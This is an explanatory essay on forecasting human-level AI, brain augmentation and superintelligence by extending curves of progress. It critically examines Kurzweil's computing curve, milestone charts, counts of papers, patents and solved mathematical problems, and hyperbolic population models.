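# Forecasting human-level AI, brain augmentation and superintelligence by extending a curve of scientific progress

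## What it means to forecast intelligence from a curve

A curve of attainment plots some measure of scientific or technical achievement over time, and a forecaster extends it past the present to estimate when a future advance will occur. The practice goes back at least to the American historian Henry Adams in 1904. Later writers have used such curves to predict when machines will match human intelligence, when people will be able to increase their own intelligence, and when either machines or augmented people will far surpass present-day humans.

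The inventor Ray Kurzweil, now at Google, has made the best-known forecasts of this sort. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he kept to two dates he had published long before. He predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that its written conversation will be indistinguishable from a person's. He also predicts that "the Singularity" will come around 2045, by which time people will have multiplied their mental powers millions of times by joining their brains to computers.

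Both dates come from one graph, as Kurzweil explained in a radio interview, Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024). It plots the calculations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys, which have risen from 0.000007 in 1939 to 135 billion. Kurzweil estimated that doing what a human can do would take about a trillion, and that the line would reach that level in 2029. Anyone can check the line against the price of computers, but the trillion is a judgement about what a mind requires, so a critic can accept the whole line and still reject the date.

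In *A singularity q + a*, Kurzweil (2005) used a much higher threshold for 2045. He chose it as the year in which the machine intelligence being created would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence of 2005. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation step by step in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) and could not find a good reason for the factor of a billion. By Kurzweil's figures, the computers built in a single year would already equal the human race in intelligence in the early 2030s, and AI Impacts thought it unclear why that would not be disruptive enough.

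### Three destinations

Human-level AI is AI that can do people's intellectual work about as well as they do. The *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online study guide, lists some questions this definition leaves open, including which tasks count, which humans set the standard, and whether a machine qualifies if it does worse work but costs far less. Farm machinery would have passed long ago if the test were replacing most workers. ZME Science quotes Kurzweil as meaning the ability of the most skilled humans in a given domain, with perhaps a few years' delay for things like Oscar-winning screenplays. He predicts that AI will reach this level in 2029, and that in the same year it will pass the Turing test and become artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as doing everything any human can do but better. These three tests differ considerably in difficulty.

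The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998). He defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they can't do some things a person can, such as hold a conversation.

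Brain augmentation means raising human mental ability with implants, drugs, genetic changes or a direct link to computers. Kurzweil places it between human-level AI and superintelligence. He expects self-improving AI and very small machines to make it possible in the 2030s to connect the upper layers of the brain to remote computers. The artificial part of a person's mind would soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. The superintelligence he forecasts for 2045 would therefore be partly human, which is why he describes AI as an extension of people and not a competitor.

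Other writers connect the three differently. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought that augmentation might get there first. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up", together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
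- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Two of these rely on machines and two on people, though the division is loose. Later in the essay, Vinge grouped networks with the human routes under the name "intelligence amplification". He suspected that amplification was the much easier route, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in humans, and building on a working mind should be simpler than understanding it and then making another.

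Vinge said that only the first three routes on the list depend largely on computer hardware. The "amazingly steady curve" of hardware led him to expect superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and to say that he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. A forecast for biological improvement would need a different curve, which he did not offer.

### How things grow

Most people assume that change over the next few decades will continue at about the current pace. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, called this the "intuitive linear" view and explained that people hold it because a short enough piece of an exponential curve looks straight.

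A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per unit of time, so its doubling time is constant too. Kurzweil illustrated this with the old story of the inventor of chess, who asks for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after it. After 32 squares, the inventor has about 4 billion grains, a large field's worth. After all 64, the total is about 18 million trillion.

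In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth, the S-curve, starts out exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. The table shows an invented quantity along each path, starting at 1 and doubling in the first ten years in every case.

| Year | Exponential | Exponential, counted in doublings | Hyperbolic | Logistic (ceiling 16) |
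|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.8 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 19 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 20 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 16 | 4 | none | 9.3 |
| 60 | 64 | 6 | none | 13.9 |

The hyperbolic column has no values after year 20 because the formula goes to infinity there. A real quantity would stop following the formula before then. The exponential and logistic columns pose a greater problem for forecasting. For nearly twenty years they differ by only a few per cent, which is well within the noise of most historical data, but by year 60 they differ more than fourfold.

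As the column of doublings shows, equal distances on a logarithmic scale represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, hyperbolic growth bends upward, and logistic growth levels off. Forecasters like the scale because people can easily see whether a line is straight. NZ Herald describes Kurzweil presenting his computing graph on this scale and saying that the diagonal line showed why the Singularity was only 20 years off.

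### The basic formula

If growth is exponential, the date follows from three numbers. Call the present value x, the threshold M and the doubling time T. After t years the quantity has gone through t/T doublings and stands at x × 2^(t/T). Setting this equal to M and taking logarithms to base 2 gives

years to the threshold = T × log2(M ÷ x).

The base-2 logarithm of the gap is the number of doublings still needed. A thousandfold gap requires log2(1,000), or 9.97, doublings. That takes about 10 years if each doubling takes one year, or about 25 if each takes two and a half.

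The forecast date is more sensitive to the doubling time than to the threshold. Setting the threshold too low by a factor of two makes the date one doubling time too early, while getting the doubling time wrong by a factor of two halves or doubles the entire wait. The small effect of an error in the threshold is the best argument for the method, because a forecaster can be very vague about what a mind needs and still get a usable date.

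Bostrom forecast when supercomputers would match the human brain by assuming that their speed would keep doubling at a steady rate. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 ran at 1.5 trillion operations per second, and he used two estimates for the brain, 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. Reaching the lower estimate required a 67-fold increase, or about six doublings. With doubling times of 12 and 18 months, he got dates between 2004 and 2008. For the higher estimate he got about 2015 or 2024 (the formula alone gives dates up to two years earlier). The thousandfold difference between the brain estimates therefore changed the forecast by only ten to sixteen years.

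The tolerance has limits, though. Vinge reported on a 1992 workshop where a minority thought the largest computers were within three powers of ten of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, and that the shortfall might be ten powers of ten. At 18 months per doubling, computers would take about 15 years to close the smaller shortfall and about 50 to close the larger.

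The formula also gives a quick check on other people's dates. Kurzweil says that a dollar now buys 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months, which matches the doubling time he quotes. Going from 135 billion to a trillion takes another 2.9 doublings, or a little under four years. His graph ends in 2023, so the trillion would be reached in 2027, about two years before the date of 2029.

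The later date, 2045, is less plausible than the earlier one. In the reconstruction by AI Impacts, a thousand dollars buys 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. That billionfold rise is 30 doublings in perhaps 14 years, which requires a doubling time of under six months. With a doubling time of 16 months, the same rise takes 40 years and ends in the 2070s. Kurzweil had a reason to expect the faster pace in 2001, when he thought that computing followed double exponential growth, in which the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially. He reported that the doubling time had shrunk from three years before 1950 to one year by 2001. But in 2024 he described the same measure as a perfectly straight line on a logarithmic graph. If the line is straight, the 2045 date requires either much more spending on computers or a threshold lower than 10^26 calculations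 per second.

### What the forecaster has to choose

That example depended on the shape of the curve, which is one of six things that anyone making such a forecast must decide, explicitly or implicitly.

A forecaster has to choose what to measure before choosing a threshold. Calculations per dollar are easy to count, but they are only an indirect measure of intelligence. Bostrom pointed out that his dates were for the best experimental supercomputers, that AI researchers might wait up to another decade for machines as good, and that somebody would still have to produce the software. More recent forecasters have tried to measure ability directly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still extends a curve to a threshold, but it uses the time horizons measured by the research organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI completes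 with a stated success rate. The group forecasts when AI will reach a level it calls an Automated Coder, meaning that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This threshold doesn't depend on a comparison with neurons.

After choosing a measure, a shape and a threshold, a forecaster has to judge whether the causes of past growth will last. Bostrom trusted Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a chip can do, for about fifteen years. Beyond that, he thought, a forecaster has to look at what is physically possible, which does not determine when anyone will build it. Kurzweil is more confident because the trend has already continued through several technologies, from relays through vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. The forecaster also has to consider whether AI will speed up the research that produces better AI,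 and so change the curve. Finally, the forecaster has to decide how much error to admit. Vinge gave a window of 25 years, Bostrom gave a set of ranges, and Kurzweil usually gives a single year.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as when dividing by zero. The hyperbolic column above has one at year 20. The word seems to have entered this subject through the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam recalled a conversation about technical progress accelerating so fast that it appeared to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before.

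Since then, "singularity" has come to cover three separate claims. Kurzweil uses it for the steep part of a steady acceleration, where change is too fast for unaided people to follow. He says explicitly that the growth stays finite and that he borrows the word as a metaphor. Vinge uses it for a limit to prediction, "a point where our old models must be discarded". He read von Neumann as speaking only of ordinary progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. The third meaning is the intelligence explosion that the statistician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, in which machines able to design better machines set off runaway growth in intelligence.

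The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished these three claims in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He wrote that their modest versions support one another: change speeds up, smarter minds would make the future stranger, and smarter minds would be better at making minds smarter still. But the strong versions conflict. For example, extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099 contradicts the strong version of Vinge's claim, that nobody can foresee what a superior mind will do. It also contradicts the strong version of Good's claim, that progress would by then be running at the speed of machines and would have outpaced the old curve.

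Yudkowsky's objection barely weakens the forecast of human-level AI by 2029, because until machines reach that level people are still doing most of the research, and their past pace is some guide to their future pace. The objection is much more serious for 2045, a date Kurzweil reaches by extending the curve for another sixteen years after machines have caught up with people. Kurzweil argues that feedback has been part of the curve all along, because each generation of computers has helped engineers design the next. It is much less clear whether this argument still holds when the engineers are machines too, and a graph that begins in 1939 contains no example of that.

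## Choose what to count as scientific achievement

Kurzweil's dates come from calculations per dollar, which describe the output of a single industry. Forecasting from science or technology in general requires a broader measure, but neither has a natural unit. Since 1904 writers have tried energy, journals, papers, patents, lists of great events and, most recently, solved problems in mathematics. The trend depends heavily on this choice. Over the same history, progress grows steadily if measured by papers, accelerates towards infinity if measured by milestones, and has declined since 1873 if measured by inventions per person.

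### Energy, and a curve without units

In "A Law of Acceleration", the chapter of his autobiography headed 1904, Henry Adams counted the useful power people got from coal and estimated that it had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this against the power of ocean steamers. A traveller in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the sea, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower in 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough. He supposed that every American who lived to 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

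Anyone can check tons of coal and horsepower, but these measures can miss scientific progress. Quantum mechanics, antibiotics and the structure of DNA required very little energy, and much engineering consists of doing more with the same power. World energy use rose about tenfold from 1900 to 2000, whereas doubling every ten years would have produced a 1,024-fold rise. That gap is not a good reason to conclude that twentieth-century science fell short by a factor of a hundred.

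Adams tried again in 1909, this time without measuring energy. In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History" he divided the past into phases, each lasting the square root of the number of years in the one before. He gave the mechanical phase 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electrical phase would then last about 17 years and the next about four, so human thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Ending the mechanical phase in 2000 instead moved the limit to about 2025. A more serious defect is that the forecast depends on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so counting in months makes the electrical phase last five years instead of 17.

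The science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein drew an even bolder curve in a 1952 magazine article called "Where To?". He plotted human achievement against time, with no units. Heinlein wrote that the curve represented many things, including power use, transport speed, the number of scientific workers and advances in mathematics. He extended it with four dotted lines: one flat, one with diminishing returns, one continuing at the present slope, and one that kept getting steeper, which he thought was the only correct one.

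Since the vertical axis has no scale, nobody can measure the slope, compare the line with later events, or mark the height at which a machine would match a person. The graph also depends on everything on Heinlein's list rising together. Airliners fly no faster now than they did in 1970, so at least one item has stopped rising.

### Papers and patents

In *Science Since Babylon* (1961), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price counted the scientific journals founded since 1665. The total rose from about ten in 1750 to about 10,000 in 1900, growing tenfold every fifty years, or doubling every 15 years. In *Growth Rates of Modern Science* (2021), Lutz Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Rüdiger Mutz used four large databases and found that the number of publications grew by 4.1 per cent a year, doubling about every 17 years.

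These figures describe one of the longest exponential trends on record, but they fit poorly with the expectation of a singularity. The percentage growth rate has risen and fallen with wars and economic booms, but its long-run average is no higher today than the one Price found. Nobody has proposed how many papers would amount to human-level AI, so the curve has no threshold to mark its arrival.

A count of papers also gives a routine measurement the same weight as the discovery of the double helix. In *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science* (2015), the information scientist Staša Milojević tried to avoid this problem by counting the distinct phrases in equal-sized batches of paper titles, as a rough measure of how many ideas a field was working on. The periods when this measure grew did not match the periods when the number of papers grew.

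Price also noted that between 80 and 90 per cent of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive in his day. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and a career lasts 45, about seven-eighths of all scientists are alive at any time. Price pointed out that people could have said the same thing for nearly three centuries, so the figure doesn't prove that he lived at a special moment. This point bears on every measure in this field.

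Patents seem to measure invention more directly than papers do. The physicist Jonathan Huebner used them in *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), along with more than 7,000 innovations from a published history of science and technology. He divided the number of innovations in each decade by the world's population and found that the rate peaked in 1873. American patents per American peaked in 1915. He extended the decline and expected innovation per person to fall to its Dark Ages level around 2024.

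Much of this result comes from dividing by population. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2000, so the total number of innovations could treble while the number per person fell. The date of an advance depends on the total, though the rate per person is relevant to whether growth can last. American patenting recovered from the 1980s onward, and by the 2010s the patent office was granting Americans more patents per head than at the 1915 peak. Americans may have become more inventive, or companies may have found more reasons to file, and the count would rise in either case.

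### The "Countdown to Singularity"

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, plotted major events rather than papers or patents. His chart, "Countdown to Singularity", runs from the origin of life through the Cambrian explosion, mammals, primates, speech, agriculture, writing, printing and the industrial revolution to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed until the next event on the list. Both scales are logarithmic.

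The origin of life is at the top left, because it happened billions of years ago and two billion years passed before complex cells appeared. The personal computer is at the bottom right, because the World Wide Web followed only fourteen years later. The points between them fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil interprets as continual acceleration, with technology taking over smoothly from biological evolution.

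He chose these events himself, and critics accused him of picking ones that fitted the line. In response, he plotted fifteen lists of such events on one chart, drawing on sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points were more spread out but followed the same trend. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had combined thirteen such lists into 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones, and these also fell along the line.

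The extra lists show that the pattern isn't just a product of Kurzweil's taste. But they are less independent than they look, since two of the fifteen are by Modis. More importantly, modern people compiled all of them, looking back from about the same date. To see why that matters, suppose a writer lists four events that happened 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago.

| Years ago | Years to next event | Date, if the writer lives in 1500 | Date, if in 1900 | Date, if in 2026 |
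|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 900 | 1026 |
| 500 | 250 | 1000 | 1400 | 1526 |
| 250 | 125 | 1250 | 1650 | 1776 |
| 125 | none yet | 1375 | 1775 | 1901 |

Each gap is half the age of the event, so the points form a straight line on logarithmic axes. All three writers get the same line, although they have no dates in common. If the gaps keep halving, they add up to 500 + 250 + 125 + 62.5 and so on, which comes to 1,000 years. Each writer therefore finds that history is heading for a singularity in the year he is writing.

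The real data look much like this. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) dates all 28 milestones in years before 2000. Writing and the wheel are 4,907 years old, and the next milestone comes 2,470 years later. The industrial revolution is 223 years old, and modern physics comes 123 years later. Across all 27 gaps, from the Big Bang to the Internet, the median is 51 per cent of the earlier milestone's age.

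Part of the pattern is unavoidable. The next event on a list must have happened before the list was written, so a gap can never be longer than the event's age, and no point can lie above the diagonal. Points would fall far below the diagonal only if a list had many closely spaced events in the remote past, and nobody writes lists like that. History may have accelerated towards the present, but the line isn't evidence that it did, because the way people write lists would produce the same line anyway.

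### What the critics said, and Kurzweil's reply

Before Kurzweil's chart appeared, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2001) had asked in *Postscript Re* whether such trends were predictive models or a game of connect-the-dots with arbitrary milestones. The biologist P. Z. Myers later illustrated the problem with cattle. The early part of Kurzweil's chart consists of branchings on the way to humans, such as mammals and primates. Cattle have a lineage of the same length, and a biologist could mark similar branchings along it. The chart's logic would therefore imply that cattle, too, were heading for the singularity for most of the past few billion years.

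This is a good objection to the biological half of the chart, but a weaker one to the half that begins with agriculture. There, an unbiased observer would probably still find more inventions per century in the last 500 years than in the 5,000 before. We would expect this from population growth alone. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) repeats its author's earlier estimate of two breakthroughs per century per billion people, which doesn't assume that inventions speed up later invention. At that rate, the one billion people alive around 1800 would produce a breakthrough every fifty years, and today's eight billion would produce one every six. The post attributes the apparent acceleration among older milestones to list makers anchoring their timelines to the present.

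The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested a psychological reason for the habit. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he listed events separated by intervals that keep halving and converge around 2040, then questioned whether the pattern was real. People may give the same amount of memory to the last few decades as to the few centuries before them, and to the few millennia before those. Important events would then seem to be speeding up in any era, which he suggested might explain why there have always been people predicting the end.

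The chart stopped some decades short of the present. In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line to the current year and got major inventions a week apart. He wondered why the Singularity was still forty years off. The writer Kevin Kelly made the more general point on his site The Technium that a chart with such axes puts the explosion at time zero, which is the present whenever the chart is drawn.

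Kurzweil (2006) replied to both in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because a forecaster may extend a straight line only when the time axis is linear. Even then, he added, the forecaster must check that the technologies needed to continue the trend will be available. He said the milestone charts were meant only to show that progress had accelerated.

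Kurzweil is right about the axes, and his dates survive because he takes them from computing power, not from this chart. But his answer concedes that the chart, entitled "Countdown to Singularity", doesn't predict when the singularity will happen. The chart still shows acceleration, though the worked example produces the same pattern without any real acceleration.

One way around the problem is to estimate from the data when the gaps between milestones shrink to zero, instead of fixing that date at the present. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* fits a hyperbola to the milestones, much like one that fits the growth of world population and reaches infinity around 2027. The paper finds no reason to expect an explosion then, and suggests that change will more likely begin to slow. However, the gaps in lists compiled around 2000 would tend to shrink to zero early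 in this century whatever had happened in history, so the date is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Modis counts the milestones that came

Modis used the same milestones to argue against a singularity. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and he assumed that all 28 are equally important. The complexity a milestone adds is therefore proportional to one divided by the time until the next one. He calculated complexity from these gaps, with no separate measurement of it.

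Modis fitted two curves to these values, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic. Both matched the past about equally well, apart from the last point. With the Internet and the human genome dated to 1995, the exponential put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the bell curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. When a conference in Prague asked him for an update in 2021, he found none of the exponential's five milestones. He wrote that there had been many small advances "but nothing like the Internet, DNA, or nuclear energy."

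This refutes Kurzweil less directly than it seems to. Modis's exponential rises with each milestone rather than with each year, so the gaps between milestones shrink by about half each time and approach zero around 2022. This is essentially Drum's extension, which Kurzweil had disowned fifteen years earlier. Kurzweil's own rule is that the rate of major shifts doubles every decade. If one shift took the fourteen years from the personal computer to the Web, his rule implies about eleven more shifts of that size in the following thirty years. Whether eleven occurred depends on whether search engines, smartphones, social media, gene editing and other advances each count as equal to the Web, and Kurzweil gave no test for that.

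Modis's criteria could hardly have registered five milestones either. He found the milestones before 2000 by looking for clusters in other people's lists, but relied on his own judgement for later years. His clusters can also span almost two decades. One holds the Second World War, nuclear energy, the transistor, DNA and Sputnik, so five great events between 2009 and 2021 would have merged into a single milestone. He could have registered that milestone if he had thought any event deserved it.

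Modis also dates an event from when society begins to feel it, so his milestones lag behind the research. Researchers made the main advances behind today's AI in the 2010s, during a period in which he counted no milestones. He later added AI as a milestone, dated 2023, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025).

The count now stands at one milestone, AI, which came 28 years after the previous one. The exponential had predicted a gap of 14 years and the bell curve 38, so the bell curve was closer, though neither did well. Modis refitted the bell curve to 14 milestones of human history, concluded that complexity is at its peak, and expects the next milestone around 2050. Modis acknowledges that AI can't be scored until the next milestone comes, so the claim of a peak rests on the thirteen milestones before it. If a future list includes a separate milestone in 2026,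 the gap after AI will be three years instead of about 27, AI's score will be about nine times what the curve predicts, and the peak will disappear.

Modis also considers whether recent milestones will be remembered. He recalls being told that Facebook belonged on the list, and asks whether people a thousand years from now will know what it was. He answers that the very greatest events will be remembered, and that the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance on, determine most of the fit. The dates on his own list have changed, which is not encouraging. In the set of 28, *Homo sapiens* appeared 555,000 years ago and people tamed fire 325,000 years ago. The table in Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, reverses their order, with fire at 700,000 years and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000. It also moves the invention of agriculture from 19,200 years ago to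 about 10,000.

### Counting solved problems

Counting solved problems avoids some of this trouble. Someone states each problem before anyone knows the answer, so a historian cannot pick it afterwards to fit a curve. In mathematics, people also usually agree on whether a proof is correct.

Even so, counting solved problems takes care. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of problems that Paul Erdős posed. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that 111 of these changed from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier, and their status changed only because somebody had found or checked the old proof. A curve of those changes would therefore partly measure updates to the list rather than new mathematics.

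On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers containing AI-generated results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. Counting only full solutions therefore gives about 234 achievements, counting every problem with a result gives 372, and counting papers gives 722. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. On average a result took about three hours of the computing that ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscribers use. Because each result takes so little computing, the number of solutions in a given month depends partly on how many problems a company decides to try.

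Solutions also differ in importance. One of the October papers proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a certain strip where mathematicians had never been able to rule them out. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which places all the function's nontrivial zeros on one line. For the zeta function, the October result is a small part of the November one. A tally counts them as two solutions, although the first adds very little to the second.

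*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, early December 2026) is the most useful attempt at a proper count so far. It ranks open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and takes the top 100. People and AI systems resolved 32 of these in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

Thirty-two solutions in six months is a rate of 64 a year, sixteen times the record. The average over the preceding 34 years was less than one a year, so a forecaster who extended that trend in spring 2026 would have expected about half a solution by December.

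AI results do not seem to rely on counterexamples more than human results do. Counterexamples might be easier for AI because a single object can refute a general claim, and a computer can search for that object. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade. The share in OpenAI's release is similar, at 78 of 372 results, or 21 per cent.

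Mentions are an imperfect measure of importance. Researchers write more papers in fashionable fields, and a problem that stayed open until 2026 had decades longer to collect mentions than one solved in 1995. This could make earlier years look less productive than they were, but it could hardly produce a sixteenfold jump, and a different ranking supports the same conclusion. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by having AI models judge which of two matters more, taking into account fame, reach across fields and practical effect. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's single release contained proofs for 90 of those 500.

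However, a curve of this count can't be extended very far. At most 68 of the top 100 problems can still be open, and at the current rate they would all be solved within about thirteen months. New problems can replace them, but the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) doubts that they will be as good. Anyone can invent an open problem, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but very few problems teach mathematicians anything when they are solved, and AI is using up the good ones. If the count drops in 2028, we won't be able to tell from the curve whether AI has slowed down or the list has run out.

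### From mathematics to science as a whole

The jump shows that a field's past pace doesn't limit its future pace, and that its progress can depart from a trend of more than thirty years within months. It is much weaker evidence about how soon other fields will follow. Mathematicians already had a long list of precise questions, answering them takes no laboratory, and a computer can check a fully written-out proof at once. A biologist who gets a brilliant idea from an AI system still has to grow the cells, and a doctor still has to wait to see whether patients live longer.

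The jump's effect on a general index depends on the weight given to mathematics. If mathematics makes up 3 per cent of science, a sixteenfold rise in its output would lift the total by 45 per cent, about as much as nine years of growth at 4.1 per cent a year. If it makes up 1 per cent, the gain is 15 per cent, and no fact about mathematics determines which weight is right. These figures also leave out any later benefit to other sciences, which could be larger than the direct gain.

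That benefit has not arrived yet. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One of them is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that engineers use widely, but the gain is so slight that he does not expect anybody to deploy it soon. He has no doubt that practical uses would follow once mathematicians had absorbed the new ideas, because advances in mathematics have always helped the rest of science eventually. The delay is a problem for Heinlein's kind of graph, which put advances in mathematics and the speed of transport on the same line, because in 2026 mathematics advanced sharply while transport got no faster.

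## Choose the shape of the curve

After choosing a measure, a forecaster needs a formula to extend it, and several formulas usually fit the past about equally well. World population is a good example because demographers know its history fairly well and anyone can now check the forecasts. There were about 1.65 billion people in 1900 and about 3 billion in 1960. The table extends that record with a curve that levels off at 10 billion, with steady growth of 1 per cent a year, and with a hyperbola that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published in 1960. All three are within about 10 per cent of the population estimates for 1900 to 1960.

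| Curve | Billions in 1990 | Billions in 2020 | Year it reaches 25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 10 billion | 3.9 | 4.8 | never |
| Exponential, 1 per cent a year | 4.0 | 5.5 | 2173 |
| Hyperbolic | 5.0 | 26.6 | 2019 |
| Actual population | 5.3 | 7.8 | not reached |

Someone forecasting in 1960 when the world's population would reach 25 billion could therefore have got no date, a date two centuries away, or a date within a working lifetime, depending on the curve they chose. The hyperbola was the most accurate of the three by a wide margin in 1990, but by 2020 it was the least accurate, with a population estimate more than three times too high.

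Because fit alone does little to show which shape is right, forecasters usually defend their choice with a theory of what causes the growth. Kurzweil published such a theory for computing in 2001.

### Kurzweil's equations

In his model, V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge. He also assumed that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, because engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Together the two assumptions give

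dW/dt = k × W,

where k is a constant. Knowledge grows by a constant percentage a year, and so does computing power. This is ordinary exponential growth, and Kurzweil's algebra is right up to this point.

However, his data on 49 calculators and computers showed the doubling time getting shorter over the twentieth century. To explain this he added spending on computers, which he took to be growing exponentially as well. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to computing power multiplied by spending:

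dW/dt = k × e^(at) × W,

where a is the growth rate of spending. Dividing both sides by W shows that the percentage growth rate of knowledge is k × e^(at), which itself rises exponentially. The solution is

W = W₀ × exp[(k/a) × (e^(at) − 1)],

where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. This is a true double exponential.

Kurzweil published a different answer, a simplified expression that does not solve his own equation: V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc × t))^(Cd × t). He called it a double exponential, but raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the expression equals Ca × Cb^(Cc × Cd × t²). Its percentage growth rate therefore rises by the same amount each year.

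The two formulas are hard to tell apart using twentieth-century data. If the doubling time was three years in 1930 and two years in 1958, which is close to what Kurzweil reported, the formula with t² gives a doubling time of 1.3 years in 2001 and the double exponential gives 1.1 years. By 2100 the doubling times are nine months and three months, respectively. From 2001 to 2100, computing power doubles about 104 times under the t² formula and about 205 times under the double exponential.

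The slip has no effect on Kurzweil's forecasts, because he did not use the expression to make them. He fitted a separate formula to the historical machines:

log10 of calculations per second per $1,000 = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

The exponent in this formula does grow exponentially. The formula gives doubling times of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.0 in 1958 and 1.2 in 2000, and it reproduces all four of the essay's dates for brain-equivalent computers to within a year. The error therefore damages his explanation of the curve, but the curve's accuracy depends on the data.

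Kurzweil's first assumption, that computing power is proportional to knowledge, matters more than the algebra. He called it conservative because separate improvements to a chip multiply one another's effects. A more general model is dW/dt = k × W^p, and Kurzweil chose p = 1. If the doubling time starts at ten years, W grows 1,024-fold in a century with p = 1, but only 194-fold with p = 0.9. With p = 1.1, it reaches infinity after 144 years, and with p = 1.5, after 29.

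Nobody knows p for computer design to one decimal place. If improvements multiply as Kurzweil described, computing power rises exponentially with knowledge, and the model reaches infinity at a finite date whatever the constants are. His claim that growth rates stay finite therefore depends on an assumption he thought too cautious. He had used that claim to explain that "singularity" was a metaphor.

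### Hyperbolic growth and the doomsday of 2026

Von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had already applied the case where p is about 2 to people. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population down. The three argued that humans differ because they communicate and cooperate, so that a larger population can be better at keeping its members alive. If so, the percentage growth rate rises with the number of people. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

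population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99.

The formula divides by zero at 2026.87, in November 2026. Because the exponent is so close to 1, halving the time left before then very nearly doubles the population, so each doubling takes about half of the time that remains. Shendruk (2026) calculates in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the doubling time was about 30 years in 1960 and, on the formula, would shrink to five years in 2016 and six months in late 2025.

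The exact day was a joke. According to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

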